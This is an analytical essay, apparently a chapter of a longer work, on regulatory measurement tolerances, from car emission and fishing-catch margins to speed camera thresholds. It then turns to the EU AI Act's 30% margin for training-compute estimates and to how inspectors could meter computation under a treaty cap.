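Dutch data suggest that tax incentives widened the gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions. The Netherlands exempted cars from tax if their official emissions were low enough, so a manufacturer gained much more from using the last gram of a permitted margin if that brought a car under the threshold. TNO found a particularly large gap for low-emission cars there and thought the exemptions had probably caused it. TNO (2018) used fuel-card records to estimate the average Dutch gap at about 46 g/km. The gap had grown over the previous decade, at first mainly among fuel-efficient small and medium-sized cars.

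The EU later replaced the test with a more demanding one, and for a transitional period software converted the new results into equivalents of the old ones. European Commission (2017) rules said that manufacturers should not use the tolerances to lower their values artificially. The rules provided for random physical tests, and for a correction if a manufacturer had declared a value lower than the tolerance allowed. It is hard to tell whether this changed behaviour because, as ICCT complained, public databases did not distinguish measured from declared values. Publishing both would have shown how much of the tolerance each manufacturer used.

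### The conformity factor for nitrogen oxides

The EU's Euro 6 standard limits diesel cars to 80 mg/km of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs. In normal driving, many diesel cars emitted far more than the limits allowed. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, blames both weak test procedures and weak enforcement. The remedy was to test cars on the road with a portable instrument that analyses their exhaust.

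Portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory, so the EU multiplied the 80 mg/km limit by a "conformity factor". A factor of 1.5 allows a car to emit 120 mg/km in the road test. The first factor was much higher, at 2.1. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) says that it was meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually, rather than to cover measurement error. Only the second step, the factor of 1.5, was supposed to require full compliance with the limit, plus a margin for the instrument.

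DieselNet's guide to the rules, *EU*, lists the successive factors set in law. The JRC's estimates come from DieselNet's *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2020) and *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021).

| Factor | Road limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | temporary legal limit |
| 1.5 | 120 mg/km | first version of the final limit |
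| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | revised final limit |
| 1.32 | 106 mg/km | JRC estimate of what instrument error justified, 2020 |
| 1.23 | 98 mg/km | JRC estimate, 2021 |

The factor of 2.1 added 88 mg/km to the limit. By the 2021 estimate, instrument error justified only 18 mg/km of that. The rest was a concession to industry, but calling the whole amount a conformity factor made it look like a technical correction.

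The JRC last reduced its estimate partly because the uncertainty of the exhaust flow meter in urban driving fell from 10% to 7.5%, and partly because it improved its statistical treatment of drift in the instrument's zero point. *Why MEPs must withdraw dirty diesel's 'license to pollute'*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that in 2017 the JRC had already reported an uncertainty of 24% for the better instruments. A legal margin based on those instruments would have removed any excuse for using worse ones.

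This does not prove that manufacturers used the margin, because Transport & Environment describes what the law allowed, and a car may emit less. The Commission says in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* that road testing caused a major fall in the emissions of all new types of vehicle. It was judging its own policy, but the claim is plausible, because a limit of 168 mg/km on the road can be stricter than a limit of 80 mg/km in a laboratory test that cars can pass while emitting more on the road.

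After the test, analysts correct the raw readings for how demanding the drive was, and this calculation can also leave leeway. TNO (2017) found that the corrections could be large in either direction and partly depended on the vehicle, which made them "prone to exploitation". Reducing the conformity factor would not remove this leeway.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in the EU's courts in the summer of 2016. They argued that the regulation would stop them from restricting polluting cars on their streets, according to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others*. In December 2018 the General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to amend the Euro 6 limits when it introduced the road test, and annulled part of the regulation, EUbusiness reported.

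The higher court reversed this in January 2022 because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The ruling left open whether officials may double a legislated limit by calling the increase a tolerance. The General Court's answer seems right for the part of the factor unrelated to measurement.

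### Fish estimated at sea and weighed in port

The captain of an EU fishing vessel estimates the weight of each species on board and records it in a logbook. The fish are then weighed on landing, and the two figures may normally differ by up to 10% for each species, according to World Fishing. Authorities use the logbooks to track how much of its quota a fleet has caught. A fleet that always under-recorded its catch by 10% would stay within the margin and appear to have more quota left than it did, at least until the landed weights corrected the total.

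The margin was previously 8% for certain stocks. When the Commission proposed 5%, the British industry objected in NFFO's *Constant Vulnerability to Prosecution With No Purpose* that a monkfish can lose up to 15% of its weight during a trip. Governments settled on 10%, which the industry still considered unachievable for small amounts of by-catch, according to NFFO's *10% Margin of Tolerance from 1st January*.

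The industry had some evidence on its side. For MRAG's *Margin of Tolerance* (2007), a study for the British government, observers joined five fishing trips in 2005 and 2006. They counted the crates of fish themselves and multiplied by each vessel's standard weight for a full crate. The vessels recorded 54 catches of at least 50 kg of one species:

| Difference between vessel's estimate and landed weight | Catches |
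|---|---|
| Within 8% | 20 (37%) |
| Within 15% | 29 (54%) |
| Within 20% | 40 (74%) |

If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, these figures would imply a standard deviation of 17 to 20%. A 10% margin would then flag more than half of all honest estimates. Limiting false alarms to 5% would require a margin of about 35%, which would be useless against deliberate cheating. French tuna companies told FiskerForum that they estimated they exceeded the margin on about one trip in two, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They had an interest in saying so, but honest guesswork would produce errors in both directions.

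In the British study, the crews underestimated 34 of the 54 catches and overestimated 17. The observers' figures were too low just as often, so the most likely cause is a systematic error in the method both groups used, such as crate weights that were too low, rather than under-reporting by the crews. MRAG drew no firm conclusion because the trips were few and not randomly chosen.

Stronger evidence of misreporting comes from the Baltic, where Swedish vessels catch herring and sprat together. Danish inspectors checked Swedish vessels 19 times in early 2019, according to *Pelagic trawlers report false catch figures and undermine sustainable management* (2019) by the environmental group FishSec. The vessels had reported that 56% of their catch was herring, but the inspectors found 27%.

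Suppose such a catch weighs 100 tonnes and contains only the two species. The crew has caught 73 tonnes of sprat but reports 44, recording the other 29 as herring. A 10% margin on sprat would allow about 7 tonnes of that error, but a 10% margin on the total catch would allow all 29, because the reported total is correct.

The quotas were probably the motive. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *One fish or two fish* (2014), a model of the Swedish fleet showed that vessels first overreported herring and later underreported it, in line with the imbalance between the quotas for the two species. The model's estimates suggest that about half the catch of some parts of the fleet may have been misreported between 2002 and 2007. The 10% rule came later, so it cannot have started the practice.

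A more recent test checks the digits of reported weights for signs of misreporting. In many natural data sets, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and only about 5% with 9. This pattern is called the Newcomb–Benford law. In *Using the Newcomb–Benford law to detect species misreporting in mixed pelagic catches* (2025), Quesada, Cardinale and colleagues applied the law to Baltic data from 1999 to 2021. Catches from scientific surveys fitted it, but Swedish logbooks and landing declarations did not.

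Quesada and colleagues caution that this does not prove misreporting, let alone intent. Honest rounding to the nearest tonne would also distort the digits. The failure of the landing declarations is more worrying, because the margin relies on correct landed weights. But Swedish authorities had used the logbooks to divide the landed weights between fishing areas, so the landing data were not fully independent of the logbooks.

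Weighing in port has been unreliable elsewhere too. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes crews and buyers using unapproved scales, failing to weigh all the fish, and making improper deductions for ice and water. Misreporting accounted for almost 80% of suspected infringements in the Baltic. A narrower logbook margin would do little to prevent this, because the landed weight can be falsified to match a false estimate.

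The EU revised the margin in 2023 and loosened it for the hardest cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) cites the difficulty of estimating small quantities, and of estimating each species when a vessel lands its catch unsorted. Vessels that catch tropical tuna, fish meant for industrial use, or small pelagic fish such as herring can qualify for an exemption if they use listed ports with controlled weighing, under European Commission rules from 2024. The Fishing Daily's *EU approves first ports for application of new margin of tolerance rules* (2025) reported that the first list had seven ports, six in Denmark and one in Latvia.

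Environmental groups had opposed a looser margin for tuna. *The EU purse seine fleet in the Indian Ocean*, a briefing against the change, says Spanish inspectors found that Spain's fleet had exceeded its quota by 1,309 tonnes. It says much of the yellowfin tuna was recorded as bigeye, which sells for up to twice as much. The Irish Wildlife Trust's *Discussions on Control Measures for Fisheries reach a conclusion* blames an earlier switch to a total-catch margin for ecological decline in the Baltic, but it illustrates the danger with a hypothetical vessel rather than catch data.

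The exemption is sensible if ports weigh the fish properly, because it replaces a poor measurement with a good one. If they do not, it removes one of the few checks on which species a vessel has caught. It is too early to know which will happen, since many of the 2023 changes applied only from January 2026.

### Drivers and the speed camera threshold

The clearest test of whether people respond to a tolerance was on a two-lane rural road in Finland. The authorities lowered the speed cameras' threshold from 20 km/h over the limit to 4 km/h over, and told the public. Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo compared speeds before and after the change with those on a control road in *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety*. Mean speed fell by 2.5 km/h and the share of vehicles above the limit by 11.8 percentage points.

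ETSC (2010), a presentation from the European Transport Safety Council, reports that that share halved. About 24% of vehicles must therefore have been speeding before the change. The other three-quarters kept to the limit, although they could have exceeded it by up to 20 km/h without triggering the cameras. The police processed no more offences than before, even though the threshold was 16 km/h lower, so the drivers who had been using the tolerance must have slowed down. The trial covered only one road, and its results don't separate the effect of the lower threshold from that of the publicity.

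Drivers can aim to stay just under a threshold only if they know where it is. A suburb of Prague sends tickets only to drivers at least 14 km/h over the limit but has never announced this, and drivers there do not cluster just below that speed. On German motorways, where penalties rise at published speeds, drivers tend to stay below those speeds, according to *Drivers avoid tough penalties by staying under threshold* (2017), which summarises research by Christian Traxler and colleagues. In Finland, however, drivers do not slow down to stay below the known speed at which fines start to depend on income, even though these fines can exceed €100,000.

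Clusters in official records can also mislead. Police officers in Florida write down a lower speed to reduce the driver's fine, so nearly a third of speeding tickets there are for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75. From the records alone, drivers seem to be carefully staying under that threshold.

A very small tolerance can lose public support. About half of the speeding violations in Estonian police data were only 2 to 3 km/h over the limit, according to ERR News' *Police to relax speed camera fine threshold*. The police proposed raising the threshold, and a member of parliament who supported them said that fines at that level were no longer about road safety.

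## The EU's 30 percent margin for training compute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies mainly on a figure that the regulated company calculates, whereas police and port inspectors can measure speeds and fish themselves. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market, estimate that number by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report.

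### The rule and its status

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Large training runs take months of planning, so the Commission expects a first estimate before the main run begins. It gives this early timing as one reason for the margin. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain the method. With a 30% margin, the actual compute in that example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

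In April 2025 the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed presuming that an approximation was valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. That draft set no limit on total error, so a provider could have combined several such approximations. The final text replaced the 5% rule with an overall margin of 30%.

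The Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no later version. The EU amended the Act that July but left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

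*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026). The Commission's requests for this information did not imply that any company had broken the rules. The 30% margin has apparently not yet come up in a public enforcement case.

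### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Utilisation is usually 20 to 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the JRC (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

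One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would be 2.6 × 10²³ if the true utilisation was 20%, and 7.9 × 10²³ if it was 60%. A provider can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider usually has to guess.

The second method starts from the model:

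compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are counted.

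Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which increases with the text's length. A detailed calculation that includes this work gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula's result is about 6% too low. The gap is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

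The hardware method gives a plausible cross-check. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at peak speed could perform 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day. At 40% utilisation, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 68 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say such runs usually last. An outsider who knew the hardware and the length of the run but not the utilisation could only place the total between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10²⁵. For this model, even the lowest figure is well above the EU's threshold.

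### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both methods. On average, the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An earlier study they cite found that the methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Some of the 23 pairs probably differed by more than that, since a factor of two is less than one standard deviation above the average.

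Both comparisons test the methods against each other, not against the true value. If a developer forgot to mention a whole phase of training, the two estimates could agree closely and both be too low.

The average difference, a factor of 1.4, is also larger than the EU's margin. A provider can apply both methods carefully and get 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one and 1.19 × 10²⁵ from the other. The guidelines let the provider choose the method, so it could report the lower figure and not have to submit a notification.

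To prevent this, Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this example the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, but the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under it. Although the choice of average rarely matters, regulators would have to specify which one to use.

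### What the margin does near the threshold

The Commission measures the 30% from the reported figure, so the true value may lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times the report.

| Reported compute (FLOP) | True value, if the report is accurate to 30% | Must the provider notify? | Did the model cross 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ | no | possibly |
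| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.29 × 10²⁵ | no | possibly |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ | yes | possibly |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 1.95 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes |

Because the 30% margin is measured from the reported value, a report rules out training compute above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if it is below about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and proves that the threshold was crossed only if it is above about 1.43 × 10²⁵. If the Commission had measured the margin from the true value, a report of 8 × 10²⁴ could have corresponded to true compute of up to 1.14 × 10²⁵, and only reports below 7 × 10²⁴ would have ruled out a crossing.

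The margin sets how accurate a provider's estimate has to be. Unlike a speed camera's tolerance, it does not excuse a result above the limit. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP must still report it, even though the figure is within 30% of the threshold.

The guidelines do not attach a confidence level to the 30%. If it covers 95% of honest estimates, the standard deviation is about 15%. A provider whose model truly took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then have about a 13% chance of estimating less than the threshold of 10²⁵. At 1.5 × 10²⁵ the chance falls to about 1%. Honest errors of this size would therefore rarely make a model that is far over the threshold appear to be under it.

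They also would not hide a fast-growing developer for long. According to figures in Erben and colleagues' study, the largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer's training compute grows by 30% in about two months.

### Who benefits from the doubt

The margin benefits a provider whose estimate falls below the threshold, because the provider chooses the method and judges the accuracy itself. The Commission expects the provider to document its assumptions and uncertainties, but requires a notification only when the estimate reaches 10²⁵ or the provider can foresee that it will. The Commission may therefore never see an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ unless it asks.

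The Act requires a provider to notify once it knows that it has crossed the threshold, so the margin presumably does not protect deliberate understatement. But a provider whose best estimate is 1.04 × 10²⁵ could report 8 × 10²⁴ and still be within 30%, and an outsider would struggle to prove what the provider knew.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a low compute estimate does not guarantee that a powerful model escapes the rules.

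The Commission could have given the public the benefit of the doubt by adding a guard band, requiring notification whenever the top of the provider's range exceeded 10²⁵. A provider with a 30% error would then have had to notify the Commission of any estimate above 7.7 × 10²⁴, and one with a 5% error of any estimate above 9.5 × 10²⁴. Providers would have had a reason to measure better, but also to exaggerate their accuracy, as countries would have had under the proposed undershooting rule for Kyoto.

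### What counts as training compute

A provider also has to decide which calculations belong in the total. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the European Commission interprets this as everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Under its guidelines, providers should count:

- all computation that directly updates the model's parameters
- the generation of synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces) if the data are not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards
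- the training of any existing models that the provider merges into the new one or uses as its starting point

They need not count:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data
- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one
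- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the new model's answers
- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory

These choices can change the total by far more than 30%. In each of the following hypothetical cases, whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on how the compute is counted.

| Case | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: published or kept private | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
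| Distillation: parent model left out or included | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Four combined models: largest one or sum of all | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Peak speed: for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

**Synthetic data.** Suppose a provider spends 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a model on text that another model of the same size generated. It keeps only the best tenth of the text and uses each token once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. The provider generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, which takes 20 operations per parameter, so the total for each token kept is 26 operations per parameter instead of six.

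If the data stay private, all the compute used to generate them counts, and the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵. As the guidelines are worded, the provider could publish the data and count only 3 × 10²⁴ for the same model. The Commission excludes public synthetic data for a practical reason: nobody may be able to tell it from other public text.

Generating data can take even more computation than this. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

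Erben and colleagues would count the games AlphaGo Zero played, because those games depended on the model's state at the time, but not synthetic data that other models could reuse. They concede that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data as something to count. A provider that buys such data may not know how many samples the seller threw away. Keeping one sample in two instead of one in ten would reduce the example's total from 26 operations per parameter to 10.

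A provider could train a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then use it to teach a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a process called distillation. The parent's training compute does not count towards the smaller model's total, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from the parent. The parent is over the threshold, so the Act covers it if the provider puts it on the market. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting every computation that could have affected a model's output. The count would go back through any AI model that supplied the data and stop where a human had significantly changed the input. This would close the gap for distillation, but providers would need records for data that they did not produce, and regulators would count the same parent again for each smaller model it taught.

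If a provider trains four models separately with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and builds a mixture of experts from them, the Commission's rule adds all four, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because they argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute. For models merged by averaging their parameters, they would count any shared base model once and add the compute used to train each version separately.

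Chips can work with 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 16-bit ones, but less precisely. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its format. This seems reasonable, because Erben and colleagues report that the format makes little difference to a model's ability if the number of operations is the same. But a provider using the hardware method must use the peak speed for the format it trained in. If it measures utilisation against the 8-bit speed but multiplies by the 16-bit speed, it reports about half the true total. The April draft told providers to average the peak speeds if a run mixed formats, but the final text mentions averaging only for different types of chip.

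Counting repeated calculations, which are excluded, can be enough to put an estimate outside the 30 percent margin. To save memory, a provider can discard intermediate results from processing a token and recalculate them later. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, so an estimate that included the repetition would be a third too high. Such differences may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

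*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such rules, meant to limit gaming, avoid penalising developers for reducing risk, and produce consistent results across companies and countries. The Commission's list does well at not penalising risk reduction, because a provider can test its model for dangers without adding to the count. It does worse at limiting gaming, as the synthetic data example shows.

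### The proposed 20% allowance

Erben and colleagues also propose a "practical significance threshold". Providers would not have to track minor operations in detail if these together used less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked about a particular technique.

They derived the 20% from the disagreement between the two methods. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each differs from their geometric mean by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18. They rounded this up to 20% and argued that anything smaller is within the measurement error.

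That argument treats an omission like random error, which can make an estimate too high or too low, but an omission always makes the total smaller. The Commission's guidelines contain no such allowance. If they did, and a provider left out 20% of its compute and then underestimated the rest by as much as the 30% margin permits, the true total could be about 1.6 times the reported one. Only a reported total below about 6.2 × 10²⁴ would then rule out the possibility that the provider had crossed the threshold.

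A small share of the compute can also have a large effect. The study estimates that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning, which is the proposed limit. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, one late training step used about a hundred-thousandth of the total compute and still produced a small improvement in test scores. The regulator's right to ask about particular techniques would help in such cases only if the regulator knew about those techniques.

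The strongest argument for the allowance is that the threshold is itself rough. Erben and colleagues note that regulators choose such thresholds by factors of ten. They recommend raising this one to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ now captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. An error of 20% or 30% is small compared with a factor of ten, so it changes the treatment of very few models.

### Duties instead of a ban

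Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is legal. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), a provider that does so has to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate misuse, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Both kinds of measurement error therefore do fairly little harm. After a false alarm, the provider does some extra work and can contest the classification. After a missed detection, a model slightly over the threshold goes without some safety checks until the Commission finds out and applies the rules.

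Nothing suggests that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, so one trained with 1.04 × 10²⁵ is probably no riskier than one just under the threshold. The 30% margin therefore seems tolerable for its present purpose, provided the Commission uses its power to ask for estimates that fall between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The Commission would gain more from tightening the rules on synthetic data and distillation than from reducing the margin to 10%.

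The margin would be much harder to defend for a cap that prohibited larger training runs. A false alarm could stop a lawful project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A missed violation could allow a prohibited model to be built, and notifying the government late would not undo that. Developers would also have a stronger motive to choose the lowest defensible estimate. Even if every developer was honest, a government that wanted no run to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP but accepted developers' estimates with a 30% margin would have to set the legal limit at about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

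## Metering computation under a treaty cap

A treaty that banned large training runs would need better measurements than the EU's reporting duty does, because governments would have stronger reasons to understate their computation. Researchers have proposed caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. To check compliance in a declared data centre, an inspector could use the operator's records, re-run some of the work or read a power meter. With today's methods, none of these gives a reliable total unless the operator is honest.

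### The proposed caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest cap, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both above the upper limit.

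*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The four that specify thresholds are the draft above, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring required above | Computing speed prohibited above |
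|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | none listed | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The last two rows give the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten report. They also attribute a strict limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper mentions the number only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny". Scher and colleagues have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training that a developer gives an existing model.

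Scher and colleagues give single numbers with no margin for measurement error where they set out their thresholds, and Koopmanschap and Barten list no tolerance for any of the proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial safety margin, but it would cover the imprecision of the capability tests they would use to revise the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap as a guard band because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but this leaves open how an inspector should treat a reading of 1.1 × 10²⁴.

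No state appears to have accepted a cap of this kind by December 2026. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presented a draft treaty that borrowed from those on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026), a technical paper, still refers to such agreements in the future tense.

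### Counting chips

The limits on speed in the last column would be much easier to check than the limits on total computation. 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers, and inspectors can count chips much as they counted tanks under the CFE Treaty.

A chip count also puts a ceiling on total computation. Nvidia's older A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a data centre with 1,000 of them can't exceed 8.1 × 10²³ such operations in 30 days. With 8-bit numbers, which the A100 handles twice as fast, the ceiling is 1.6 × 10²⁴. The ceiling is lower if some of the chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors keep chips powered down, and check that they stay off, wherever other methods leave doubt.

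This is a counting rule with a large guard band. Chips usually achieve 20 to 60% of their peak speed, so the ceiling for a given number format overstates the real total by a factor of 1.7 to 5. A treaty could accept that overstatement for a small data centre whose ceiling is below the cap. A large data centre's ceiling would exceed the cap within days even if it never trained anything, so inspectors need to find out what its chips actually did.

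### Logs, bills and repeated work

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer used, and for how long, for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could use these records to estimate FLOP. The cloud company applies the hardware method from the EU's guidelines to each customer, then adds up the jobs and compares them with the total chip-hours billed. Avellar and Grunewald designed the audit for possible American limits on cloud sales to foreign customers, but suggest that their methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

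Chip-hours can be counted almost exactly, so most of the error comes from utilisation. If the company has not measured utilisation, the auditor has to assume a default value or infer it from power use. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 29 days. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, that is almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposed caps. But if the true utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 60%, the total could be between half the cap and 50% above it. Comparing the jobs with the billed hours would reveal a missing job but not a wrong utilisation, since both are measured in hours.

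The audit also depends on records that the company supplies. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or chip owner, who could provide false documents. They rate the audit as moderately effective. They suggest reports twice a year, which would suit export controls better than a treaty cap, because the 29-day run in the example could have ended five months before anyone reported it.

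Ansari considers billing records ready for use now, but points out that each company's records cover only its own cloud and that none cover chips a developer owns and runs itself. He adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. As of April 2026, none of them had an independent technical way to verify these figures.

The most direct evidence would come from a counter on the chip. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and the operator's software can access them. According to estimates that Ansari cites, counters that a foreign government could trust would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Inspectors under a treaty signed in 2027 might have to work without them until the early 2030s.

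Inspectors can test an operator's logs by re-running randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on their own computers and comparing the results. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this method. Inspectors sample cans of plutonium in the same way. If 20 of the 1,000 segments in a log are false, inspectors who repeat 100 segments chosen at random have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false segment. This method can only confirm that the declared work took place. It can't detect work missing from the log, so it gives a minimum for the total but not a maximum.

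### What a power meter can establish

Every operation uses energy, whether or not it appears in a log, and inspectors can measure electricity with a meter that they own and seal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how much this tells them about the total. They start from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

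The overhead is what the machine draws for everything else, such as cooling and leakage current. The energy per operation varies, which complicates metering. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The number format had by far the largest effect, with a factor of about 13.5 between the least and most energy-intensive formats. The values of the numbers being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of 1.9, and where the chip fetched them from changed it by only 4%. Voltage also matters, but the researchers could not control it and assumed a factor of about 1.5.

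If inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can still be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Even if they also knew the overhead exactly, a given energy reading would fit either one total number of operations or about twice that number.

Metering energy for longer does not narrow the estimate of computation. If each hourly reading had a random error of 5% (an invented figure), the average of a month's 720 readings would be accurate to about 0.2%, but the measured energy would still be consistent with computing totals that differ by a factor of two. The energy used per operation depends on the kind of work, so it does not scatter around a known average from hour to hour as meter noise does. Metering more chips does not help either if they are all doing the same kind of work.

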